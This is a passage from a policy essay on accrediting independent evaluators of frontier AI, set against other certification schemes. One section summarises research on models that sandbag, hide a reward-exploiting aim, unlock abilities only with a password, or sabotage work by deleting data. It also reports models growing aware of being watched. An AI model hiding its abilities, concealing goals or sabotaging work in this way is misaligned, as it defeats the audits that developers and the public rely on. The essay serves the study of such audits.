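| Pooled funding | Paying into a fund without deciding who gets the money | The developer may still choose the evaluator and limit its access |
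| Random assignment | Admitting an evaluator they didn't choose | A poor evaluator may be on the list |
| Several evaluators with equal access | More staff time, computing power and secure access, and publication of every report | All the evaluators may want to return, and may share the same blind spots |
| Random re-checks | Keeping the tested version of the model and its logs available for a second team | The first evaluator still depends on the developer |

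Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term, but it is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent, CNBC reported. If contributions to a pooled fund were voluntary, a large developer could threaten to stop contributing after a bad report, which would put pressure on every evaluator that relied on the fund. A compulsory levy based on revenue or computing power would avoid that, but only a government could impose one.

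Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to lead IVOs to improve their methods. An evaluator that gets the same amount of work whatever it does has little reason to invest in better tests. One answer is to give more assignments to evaluators whose findings are confirmed by re-checks, much as Gujarat tied auditors' pay to accuracy in the second year, but this requires the assigning body to know which findings are right.

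Assignment, the critics' remedy, would also depend more on a good entry check than the current system does. A random draw from the invented list of self-declared evaluators would pick a competent one 60% of the time, compared with about 87% for the accredited list. A careful developer can now avoid weak evaluators on either list, but under random assignment it would have to accept whichever one it got. Developers would need a narrow right to object, for example to an evaluator with ties to a competitor, and the assigning body would have to rule on each objection so that the right didn't become a veto.

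The researchers' letter of September 2026 suggested giving several evaluators equal access, which might catch what a single evaluator misses. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their mistakes were independent, three evaluators would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they all ran similar tests in the same four days, the chance could be close to 30%. The plan also works only if all three can publish, because otherwise the developer could quote the most favorable report.

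### Can accreditation include independence rules?

Defenders of accreditation can reply that an accreditor could test independence as well as skill. SB 813 already forbids payment that depends on the result, and other rules could cover shareholdings, gifts and job offers. These rules help against crude forms of influence, but the prospect of repeat business is harder to regulate because no contract has to mention it.

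Suppose future work for a developer would earn an evaluator £500,000 in profit, and the evaluator thinks it has a 90% chance of getting that work after a favourable report but a 60% chance after a critical one. A critical report then lowers its expected profit by £150,000. That incentive to be lenient remains even if the developer pays a flat fee for every evaluation and complies fully with a ban on result-based pay. Speaking to CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry as "Is my business going to dry up?"

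An accreditor could limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client. A limit of 20% would require the evaluator to have at least five paying clients. That is difficult with so few frontier developers, though government contracts or work for ordinary businesses could provide some of the income. The limit also wouldn't make an unpaid evaluator less dependent on developers for access.

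Compulsory rotation may not be enough, since the control auditors in Gujarat produced false reports despite a three-year limit. Rotation prevents a client from rewarding an evaluator with renewal once it has to leave, but a strict auditor may also have worried about its reputation with other plants. Frontier developers are few enough that they would quickly learn which evaluators were strict.

A longer fixed term might help more. If a developer had to appoint an evaluator for three years and couldn't dismiss it early without the accreditor's consent, the evaluator would risk much less by writing a critical report in the first year. The pressure would return near the end of the term, but by then the public would have had two or more years of franker reports. The contract would also have to guarantee access, since a developer could otherwise keep the evaluator but show it nothing.

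Accreditors have no direct power over developers, but they could refuse to accredit any evaluator that signed a contract without these terms. That would work if developers needed an accredited evaluator, because they would have to accept the terms to hire one. In a voluntary scheme like California's, a developer that disliked the terms could hire an unaccredited evaluator.

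## How far an evaluator's competence can be checked

An accreditor can read the contract between a developer and an evaluator to find out whether the developer may edit the evaluator's reports, but cannot tell from any document whether the evaluator is good at testing. Buyers want to know whether the evaluator's conclusions are right, and an accreditor's checks get harder as they come closer to answering that.

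### From accounts to conclusions

| What the assessor checks | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and funding | Company filings, accounts and contracts | Personal ties and hopes of future work leave few records |
| Staff and security | Employment records, interviews, inspection of computer systems | The field has no agreed qualification to ask for |
| Written methods | A specialist reads them | The team may not follow them |
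| Conduct of a real evaluation | Observation, or the raw logs | A careful team can still run a weak test |
| Correctness of the conclusions | Comparison with a known answer | For a real model, nobody knows the answer |

An accountant could check most ownership and funding in a few days, but personal ties are harder to trace. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Its financial accounts would have revealed little of this. Many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They propose barring lead auditors from owning such shares directly and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. An assessor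 could enforce that rule once someone had decided how to treat shares held through index funds.

An evaluator's security is fairly easy to check because assessors can borrow established methods from other industries, but its skill is harder to check. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of documents on AI audits, contrasts the field with aviation, where outside auditors must complete training in the industry's quality standard. Over half of the AI documents define no explicit role for the auditor. Most of the audits they describe are only proposals, so the review is better evidence about research than about working firms. Still, an assessor looking for a professional standard would find little to use.

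Good records make it easier to judge how a team conducted an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their plans in advance, including what will count as success. An assessor could then see whether a team had changed its definition of success after looking at the results.

*Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for recording the circumstances of an AI audit, includes some items that an assessor could easily verify, such as whether the auditors hold a relevant accreditation or whether the company had paid them before. Another item is whether the time allowed was sufficient for comprehensive testing. This is harder to verify because the assessor has to judge how much testing the model required, which is a question about the substance of the evaluation.

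### What a clean result can mean

If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator can share the commands so that a second team can repeat the attack. A report that the model failed is much harder to confirm, because a better tester might have got the model to succeed by rewording the instructions, giving it other tools, or training it further on similar tasks. Even a full list of what the team tried wouldn't rule out a successful method that the team didn't think of.

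The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science of evaluation as too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a determined user might get from a model. It also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge the model's ability across the field.

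That statement was about certifying AI systems and isn't an argument against accrediting the people who test them, but it limits what accreditation can mean. If nobody can establish that a model is safe, an accreditor can't choose evaluators by checking whether the models they found safe really were.

The institute has gained a lot of experience since then, having assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a group led from the institute, suggests that the problem remains. Testers had to identify models that concealed their abilities, a behaviour called sandbagging. They could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones, and they raised false alarms over harmless models with unusual behaviour.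 The people who built the models were trying to fool the testers, so accidental sandbagging might be easier to catch. The paper calls for more research into robust ways of detecting sandbagging, though it doesn't state the institute's policy on certification.

### Giving the evaluator a known fault to find

When there is no known answer to check results against, other fields use proficiency tests, in which the assessor creates a problem with a known answer. For example, an assessor adds a known amount of lead to a water sample, sends it to a laboratory, and compares the laboratory's reading with the amount added. For AI, the assessor would train a model to have a particular fault and see whether an evaluator could find it without being told what it was.

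In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the way training rewarded its answers, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but the teams did not have equal access. The three successful teams had the model's weights (its internal parameters) and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an interface. Marks and colleagues attribute the fourth team's failure to that difference, so the result can't be used to rank the teams by skill. An accreditor using such a test to compare applicants would have to give them all the same access.

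The exercise is hard to repeat because a person who has learned the answer can't take the same test again, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics as nearly impossible. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave the 2025 model to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. An accreditor could use such agents to estimate how hard a test model is to audit before any applicant sees it. The estimate would be rough, because the agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as by losing track during a long investigation.

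Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of an audit that Anthropic uses before releasing models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within the two hours allowed. The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but left it out when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations.

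An accreditor that examined only the software would have underrated this audit. If it approved the whole team instead, it would need to reassess the team if the researcher left. The test was also easy, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide and the researcher does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits.

An accreditor could build an examination from these pieces. It would prepare several models within the scope the evaluator applied for, some with planted faults and some without, and give the evaluator about as much time as a developer would. The models without faults would need some harmless quirks; otherwise an evaluator could pass by flagging anything unusual. Taylor and colleagues also devised a scoring system that an accreditor could adapt. To win outright, their testers had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and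 no more than 50% confident that any harmless one was. A referee also graded how clearly they presented their evidence.

A similar examination could test whether evaluators can find dangerous capabilities. Taylor and colleagues describe training a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. The assessor uses the password to measure the model's true score, and the evaluator must try to raise the score without it. The gap between the evaluator's best score and the true one shows how much the evaluator missed. The locked ability could be harmless, like solving maths problems, so the examination needn't create any danger. However, a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to may be harder to unlock, so a good result would be only partial evidence of competence.

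The examination also needs enough harmless models to measure false alarms. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a provider that tried its own verification tool on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. The exercise was not a test of auditing AI agents, but it shows why numbers matter. If an evaluator raises no false alarms in $n$ independent clean cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

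$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an evaluator makes no errors on 60 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 5%. With only three cases the limit is about 63%, so an evaluator that correctly cleared three harmless models might still raise false alarms quite often.

### Planted faults and unknown ones

AuditBench, the 2026 successor to the hidden-aim study, has 56 test models. The researchers planted 14 faults, each in four models, varying how they trained in the fault and how they stopped the model from confessing it. One fault is a tendency to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questions each model, makes ten guesses about the fault, and succeeds if any guess is right.

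Averaged across its tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest of the four versions and 22% on the hardest, although all four had the same faults. An accreditor could therefore more than halve an applicant's score by changing how it makes the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which version best represents the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an evaluator that sent a developer ten accusations, nine of them wrong, would soon lose its clients.

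The AuditBench models are public, which is good for research, but applicants could practise on them, so they are unsuitable for an examination. An accreditor would have to keep its own set of models secret and replace them as applicants learned the answers. It would also need to check that each model shows its planted fault. For a separate study, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) selected seven AuditBench models according to how clearly they showed their planted fault. Without such screening, an accreditor might fail a good evaluator for missing a fault that the model barely showed.

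Even a well-made planted fault may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one narrow fault changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal workings, while a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. Applicants also know that an examination probably contains a fault. On a real job there may be none, and a tired team has to decide when to stop looking.

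The largest gap is that an assessor can only plant faults that someone has already thought of. Kane and colleagues point out that audits are limited by the situations the auditor can anticipate. With their method, the auditor doesn't have to guess what triggers a behaviour, but must still suspect the behaviour itself. The auditor trains a small share of the model's parameters on examples of the suspected behaviour, and a model that already has it in hidden form learns it faster than one that doesn't.

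The method also worked on faults that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached with full training. Two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. Natural faults like this one would make more realistic examination questions than planted ones, but an accreditor would need to find them before anyone published them.

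### How good the test has to be

The formula for the competent share of a list is easier to use here in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{competent firms listed}}{\text{incompetent firms listed}}=\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

A list based on declarations admits every applicant, so if 60% of applicants are competent, 60% of listed firms are too. The outside check in the earlier example passed 90% of competent firms and 20% of the others. That multiplies the 60-to-40 odds that a firm is competent by 4.5, so 87% of the firms that pass are competent. The check also excludes one competent firm in ten, and buyers who rely on the list won't find those firms there.

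The next table shows what it might take for a proficiency test to do as well. It assumes that a competent evaluator finds the fault in 80% of test models and an incompetent one in 40%, except in the last row, where the faults are easier to find and the figures are 90% and 70%. The table covers 100 applicants, and the number of firms is rounded.

| Entry test | Competent firms admitted, of 60 | Incompetent firms admitted, of 40 | Competent share of the list |
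|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| The test that passes 90% and 20% | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Find the fault in one model | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Find at least three faults in five models | 57 | 13 | 82% |
| Find at least six faults in ten models | 58 | 7 | 90% |
| Find at least eight faults in ten easier models | 56 | 15 | 78% |

A single test model would exclude 12 competent firms and still admit 16 incompetent ones. Using ten would reduce both errors, but much of the benefit disappears if the faults are so easy that weak evaluators find them too. Requiring firms to find seven of ten faults instead of six would raise the share of admitted firms that are competent to about 96%, but would exclude about seven competent firms instead of two.

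These figures are invented, and they assume that success on one model is independent of success on the next. An evaluator that lacks the right tool may fail on every model that requires it, so an accreditor would learn little more from testing the evaluator on ten very similar models than on one.

A long test is expensive for a small firm. Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 hours to examine five models in the first phase of their main exercise. At that rate, ten models would take 320 hours, or more than a week of full-time work for everyone at the imaginary six-person non-profit. The exercise at Anthropic took only two hours because software had already queried the models and the sabotage was blatant. An accreditor trying to save money will be tempted to use few models or easy ones, and the table suggests that doing so would admit many more incompetent firms.

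### Access, confidentiality and change

An examination result is a good guide to an evaluator's later work only if developers provide conditions similar to those of the examination. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal data, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest level, they have full access to its internal workings and can train it themselves.

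An evaluator's success can depend on its level of access. In Taylor and colleagues' study, training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, while prompting was unreliable. Training also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. An evaluator could pass an examination using this technique and then get a contract that only allowed it to prompt the model. An accreditation should therefore state the level of access at which the evaluator passed, because passing at the highest level wouldn't prove that it could manage with less.

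Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including theft of the model and accidental exposure of secrets. They describe an impasse in which developers restrict access because of these risks, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Accreditation could help, since security is one of the easier things to check. A developer that trusted an evaluator's security might give it deeper access, which could improve the evaluation. But Hurel and colleagues also recommend limiting access to what a task requires and to a fixed period, so even a very secure evaluator would not see everything.

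Confidentiality also restricts the accreditor, because assessors judging a real evaluation need logs and reports that may contain the developer's secrets. Accreditation could require evaluators' contracts to let assessors inspect this material in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with equivalent access. If the two reached different conclusions, the accreditor would know that at least one needed a closer look, though auditors who agreed might still have missed the same thing.

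Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. An evaluator's skills should last longer, but new models can make old methods less useful. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how the models behave when they believe no one is watching. An evaluator that passed a competence check in January using models that couldn't recognise a test might struggle with a new model in November, before a 12-month accreditation expired.

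Better methods will also appear during that time. Kane and colleagues published one in November 2026, but they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, so it's too early for an accreditor to require it. It would be more practical to send each accredited evaluator one or two new test models halfway through the year. One or two models are too few to reliably separate good evaluators from bad ones, so a failure should lead to a fuller examination before the accreditor considers withdrawing accreditation.

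## How declared and verified schemes have performed in other trades

No list of AI evaluators has existed long enough to show whether the evaluators on it deserve trust, so the evidence has to come from other trades. In three of the four cases here, applicants mostly vouched for themselves: privacy seals on websites, the Energy Star label on appliances, and Safe Harbor, a register of American companies that promised to protect Europeans' personal data. In the fourth, an officially approved certifier checked a breast implant maker for twelve years without detecting its fraud.

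### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe began certifying websites in the late 1990s. The companies behind it hoped private seals would spare them from regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. To display the seal, a site paid up to $7,999 a year, published a privacy policy, certified its own practices and agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaints process.

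Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked at about half a million of the most popular websites and compared those that carried the seal with those that didn't. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites with automated software. He sat on its advisory board. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman treated sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy.

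| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the TRUSTe seal. In the earlier examples, a list based on declarations was as good as the pool of applicants. TRUSTe's list was worse than the pool of websites, because untrustworthy sites were more likely to be on it. In the odds formula from the last section, the seal multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45, whereas the invented outside check multiplied the odds of competence by 4.5. (Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of all trustworthy and untrustworthy sites that held the seal, so they reflect who applied as well as who got in.)

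Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. TRUSTe verified little, so a bad site could get the seal easily, and presumably had more use for it than a site people already trusted. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 required a member to change anything.

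Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to learn to ignore TRUSTe's seal and others never did. The first members were reputable companies, which gave the seal a good reputation that later members could exploit. Old membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures are approximate because he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. They are still relevant to AEF-1, which is at the stage TRUSTe had reached in 1998, so SecureBio's openness about its four days with Astra is weak evidence of how later signatories will behave.

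One alternative explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. When Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association was weaker but still statistically significant. A better objection is that the seal covered privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware. A site could send someone hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and buyers might read "accredited AI tester" just as broadly.

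TRUSTe replied that the study had errors and relied on unexplained assumptions. It also wrote that, as an accreditation programme, it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". For a buyer, this comes close to admitting that $b$ was high.

BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, but it checked more. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and they faced about three dozen rules. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate. That difference is too small to be statistically significant, and in Edelman's table for sites with forms or downloads the estimate is unfavorable to BBBOnline, but also not significant. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates, and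 it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

TRUSTe was supposed to make FTC oversight unnecessary, but in 2014 the FTC announced a settlement of charges that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check, and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process.

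### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than their competitors. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers had put the label on over 40,000 models. In most categories, a manufacturer signed an agreement, sent in its own energy figures and certified that the product qualified.

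Between June 2009 and March 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star programme by submitting 20 fictitious products. Its investigators invented four manufacturers for them, with websites and rented mailboxes. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 products, rejected two and never responded about the other three. The table separates the products that needed outside verification from those that did not.

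| What the programme required | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own figures | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification by an outside body | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The approved products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and was the size of a small generator. Its energy figures were plausible, so the software accepted them, and officials later agreed that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor took 30 minutes to approve. When officials thought a dehumidifier's figures looked too good, they emailed the invented manufacturer and accepted its confirmation.

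Outside verification worked when officials contacted the outside body. They asked the Home Ventilating Institute, an industry laboratory, whether it had tested GAO's fan, and it hadn't. A light bulb also failed because no designated laboratory had certified it. An air cleaner was supposed to meet another laboratory's safety standard, but officials asked only the manufacturer and approved it, even though the manufacturer's website pictured a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

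GAO's test gives a rare direct estimate of $b$, the chance that a scheme admits an applicant it should refuse. For products that needed only the manufacturer's figures, $b$ was 14 in 16, or about 88%. If the scheme also admitted every genuine product, approval would multiply the odds that a product deserved the label by only about 1.1. This does not mean that most labelled products were frauds, because a real manufacturer, unlike GAO's invented companies, has a reputation to lose and might fear exposure.

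Officials defended the programme by saying that they tested some popular products after approval and that manufacturers tested each other's. GAO did not examine these checks, but earlier inspectors' reports had found them weak. There was some evidence that checks by rivals helped. Complaints from competitors led to a dispute with LG, and the Department of Energy ordered it to remove the label from some refrigerators. But a rival can buy a refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses, whereas rival AI evaluators usually lack the evidence they would need to check each other's work. Officials also mentioned the threat of prosecution for false statements, but the programme's forms cited the wrong title of the US Code.

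In December 2009, while GAO's investigation was under way, the EPA issued a plan for independent laboratories to test products in most categories before approval. GAO supported the plan but pointed out that Energy Star had begun with computers and monitors in 1992 and still approved a monitor without a test 18 years later. This is discouraging for anyone who proposes declarations now and checks later, because Energy Star was slow to add checks even with government backing, products that were easy to measure, and critics inside the government who had reported the problem for years.

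### Safe Harbor

The scheme closest in design to self-declaration for AI evaluators was the EU–US Safe Harbor. EU law restricted sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. From 2000, an American company could receive such data if it stated in its public privacy policy that it followed seven principles and declared this to the US Department of Commerce every year. The department checked the paperwork and published a list of participating companies. If a company broke its promises, the FTC could act against it for deceiving the public.

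In October 2008, Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked every entry on the Safe Harbor list. *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008) reports that the list had 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members, of which 348, or about 31%, met even the most basic requirements. He tested compliance with only one of the seven principles, which covers enforcement and settling disputes. He excluded 107 organisations because he considered their dispute services too expensive for consumers, which is a matter of judgement. But many of the others that failed had no accessible privacy policy, or had one that didn't mention Safe Harbor.

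Connolly also found 206 organisations that claimed to be members but weren't. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date. In 36 cases, a private seal scheme such as TRUSTe's was also vouching for the company's membership, though anyone could have checked the official list.

His findings also bear on how a scheme should label its members. The Commerce Department had issued a graphic for members to display. The words "we self-certify compliance with" were meant to appear in front of it but were not part of the image, and one organisation had already left them out. Only 13 of the 26 organisations that displayed the graphic met the basic requirements. Another 24 organisations claimed that the department or the EU had certified them. California's registration numbers for AI auditors could easily be mistaken for government certification too.

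Enforcement started late. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, after Connolly had published his study. European authorities were supposed to refer violations to the FTC, but it received no referrals in Safe Harbor's first ten years. The FTC's *Privacy Enforcement and Safe Harbor* (2013), a staff submission, counts ten cases, seven of them over false claims of membership.

Even if all seven false-claim cases had come from the 206 that Connolly found, the chance of being caught would have been about 3.4%. By the earlier condition, $pL > G$, the loss would have to be more than 29 times the gain to deter a false claim. The loss was usually small, because the FTC typically ordered a company to stop making the claim and accept monitoring, and imposed large fines only if the company broke the order.

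The FTC's first cases were also narrow. Privacy Law and Business International's *FTC enforcement against false Safe Harbor claims* (2010) reports Connolly's complaint that the FTC had pursued one company, Directors Desk, for falsely claiming membership but ignored its failure to name its dispute resolution service. That service charged about $4,000 to file a complaint. The FTC replied that it had received no European complaints and had seen no proof of a breach. Such proof was unlikely to appear with so few complaints and no inspections.

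By 2013, Galexia's count of false claims had risen to 427, according to the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013). Membership had grown faster, to 3,246, so the number of false claims per 100 members fell from about 19 to 13. The FTC's cases may have contributed to this fall, but we can't tell from these figures. The law firm Hunton reported that the FTC later settled with 12 more companies that had let their certifications lapse. The FTC also settled with another 13, six of which had allegedly never certified, according to Out-Law's *US regulator warns against false 'safe harbour' claims*.

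The Commerce Department became stricter about paperwork after the European Commission pressed it. It asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their applications or privacy policies in 2010, and 56% in 2013 up to September. Many weak declarations had presumably got through before. Reading the forms more carefully took little effort and made a difference, but the department did not examine what companies did with the data. The Commission noted that none of the removals from the list seemed to result from a compliance problem the department had found.

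Of these cases, Safe Harbor is also the best argument that declarations can work. Once the FTC began to look for violations in every privacy investigation, it found them at Google, Facebook and Myspace. The companies' public promises gave the agency grounds to act, and it obtained orders requiring comprehensive privacy programmes and 20 years of independent assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think tank that defended the scheme, interviewed company executives who said they took compliance seriously because they feared the FTC and damage to their reputation.

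This supports the claim that a declaration can be enforced. It is much weaker evidence that companies kept their promises, because executives have a strong incentive to say they do, and the three large cases began with violations. However, most of the false-claim cases involved companies that had joined and then failed to renew, and a lapsed registration doesn't prove that a company mishandled anyone's data. Neither Connolly nor the FTC compared members' data protection with that of similar companies outside the scheme, and that comparison would be needed to show that members kept their promises.

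### The implants that passed inspection

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants worldwide. Under the EU's medical devices directive, it needed approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to assess manufacturers. According to the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court, PIP asked TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess it. TÜV was in much the same position as an accredited AI evaluator, because a public authority had approved it and the company it was supposed to check had hired it.

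PIP had been filling many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010, about one a year, and never found a breach of the rules.

TÜV's task was to assess PIP's quality system, meaning how the company organised and documented its production. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that under the directive a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. It did have to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

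Each of the three optional checks could have exposed PIP. An unannounced inspection could have found the wrong silicone before the company had a chance to hide it. A laboratory could have analysed the gel in a finished implant. Checking purchase records might have been simplest, because a company that bought enough medical gel for, say, 10,000 implants but sold 50,000 would have to explain the difference. The certifier had a duty to act on evidence, but that duty was of limited use because the certifier did not have to look for evidence.

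In *Defective medical devices*, the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain that the same ruling found a notified body's role is to protect the people who end up with the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people could sue the body for compensation.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV, finding that it had met its obligations as a certifier. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision and sent the case to Paris. The Paris appeal court held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation later confirmed TÜV's liability in several parts of the litigation. It found that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

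In a separate case, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reported 20,000 victims in that case, so the payments would total about €60 million. A lawyer for victims estimated the total for all 400,000 women at €6 billion, though he had an interest in a high figure.

Sums like these would give a certifier a strong reason to open a few implants. TRUSTe and BBBOnline had no such reason, because TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications and BBBOnline disclaimed liability in its own. But the Paris ruling against TÜV came more than ten years after the scandal broke, and a manager deciding how many days to spend on an inspection may give little weight to a judgment that will come after he retires.

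### Who looked, and at what

| Scheme | Who checked before approval | Checks afterwards | Who paid for the checking | What a false claim cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | TRUSTe, mostly from the site's own answers | Annual in principle; the FTC alleged over 1,000 omissions | The certified sites | Rarely anything; two sites lost the seal in ten years |
| Energy Star, up to early 2010 | Government staff, contractors or software, mostly from the manufacturer's figures | Tests of some popular products; complaints from rivals | Mostly the government | Loss of the label, and prosecution in theory |
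| Safe Harbor | The Commerce Department, from the company's paperwork | Annual renewal on paper | Mostly the government | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| PIP implants | TÜV Rheinland, from documents and visits | 13 checks in about 12 years | The manufacturer | PIP closed; TÜV had to pay compensation years later |

The fact that companies paid their own inspectors doesn't fully explain these results. Government bodies ran Energy Star and Safe Harbor and had no fees to lose by being strict, but they still accepted almost anything. TRUSTe and BBBOnline both charged the sites they certified, and BBBOnline's list was, if anything, better. Payment probably did harm at TRUSTe, as it did in credit ratings and at the factories in Gujarat, but removing the incentive to be lenient helps little if nobody checks.

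Most of the successful checks used evidence the applicant had not supplied. Energy Star officials caught the fan by asking the laboratory, BBBOnline used complaint records held by its local bureaus, and Connolly compared companies' claims with the official list. The frequency of checks doesn't explain the results, since Safe Harbor members renewed every year and TÜV visited PIP about as often. TÜV seems to have relied on what PIP chose to show it during those visits.

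For an accreditor of AI evaluators, this favours raw logs over written methods, and a test model built by the accreditor over a report chosen by the applicant. It also suggests some easy improvements to a self-declaration scheme. For example, the scheme's staff could ask a developer whether an evaluator had the 20 days with a model that it declared, and phone the experts it lists.

Most of this evidence concerns sellers who lied or neglected their paperwork, which makes it a weaker guide to AI evaluators. An evaluator is itself a checker, and one that does bad work may still be honest, so the penalties in the table would not deter it. The sellers' claims were also easy to check once someone tried, since a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's energy use or identify industrial silicone. An accreditor that suspects an evaluator of missing a dangerous capability may have no comparable test.

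The size of the field also matters, and here AI evaluators have an advantage. Safe Harbor had thousands of members, and a lapsed one could keep claiming membership for years before anyone noticed. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, so an accreditor could visit them all, and someone would soon notice a false claim to be on the list. The small field removes Safe Harbor's most common fault, false claims of membership, but doesn't prevent weak testing.

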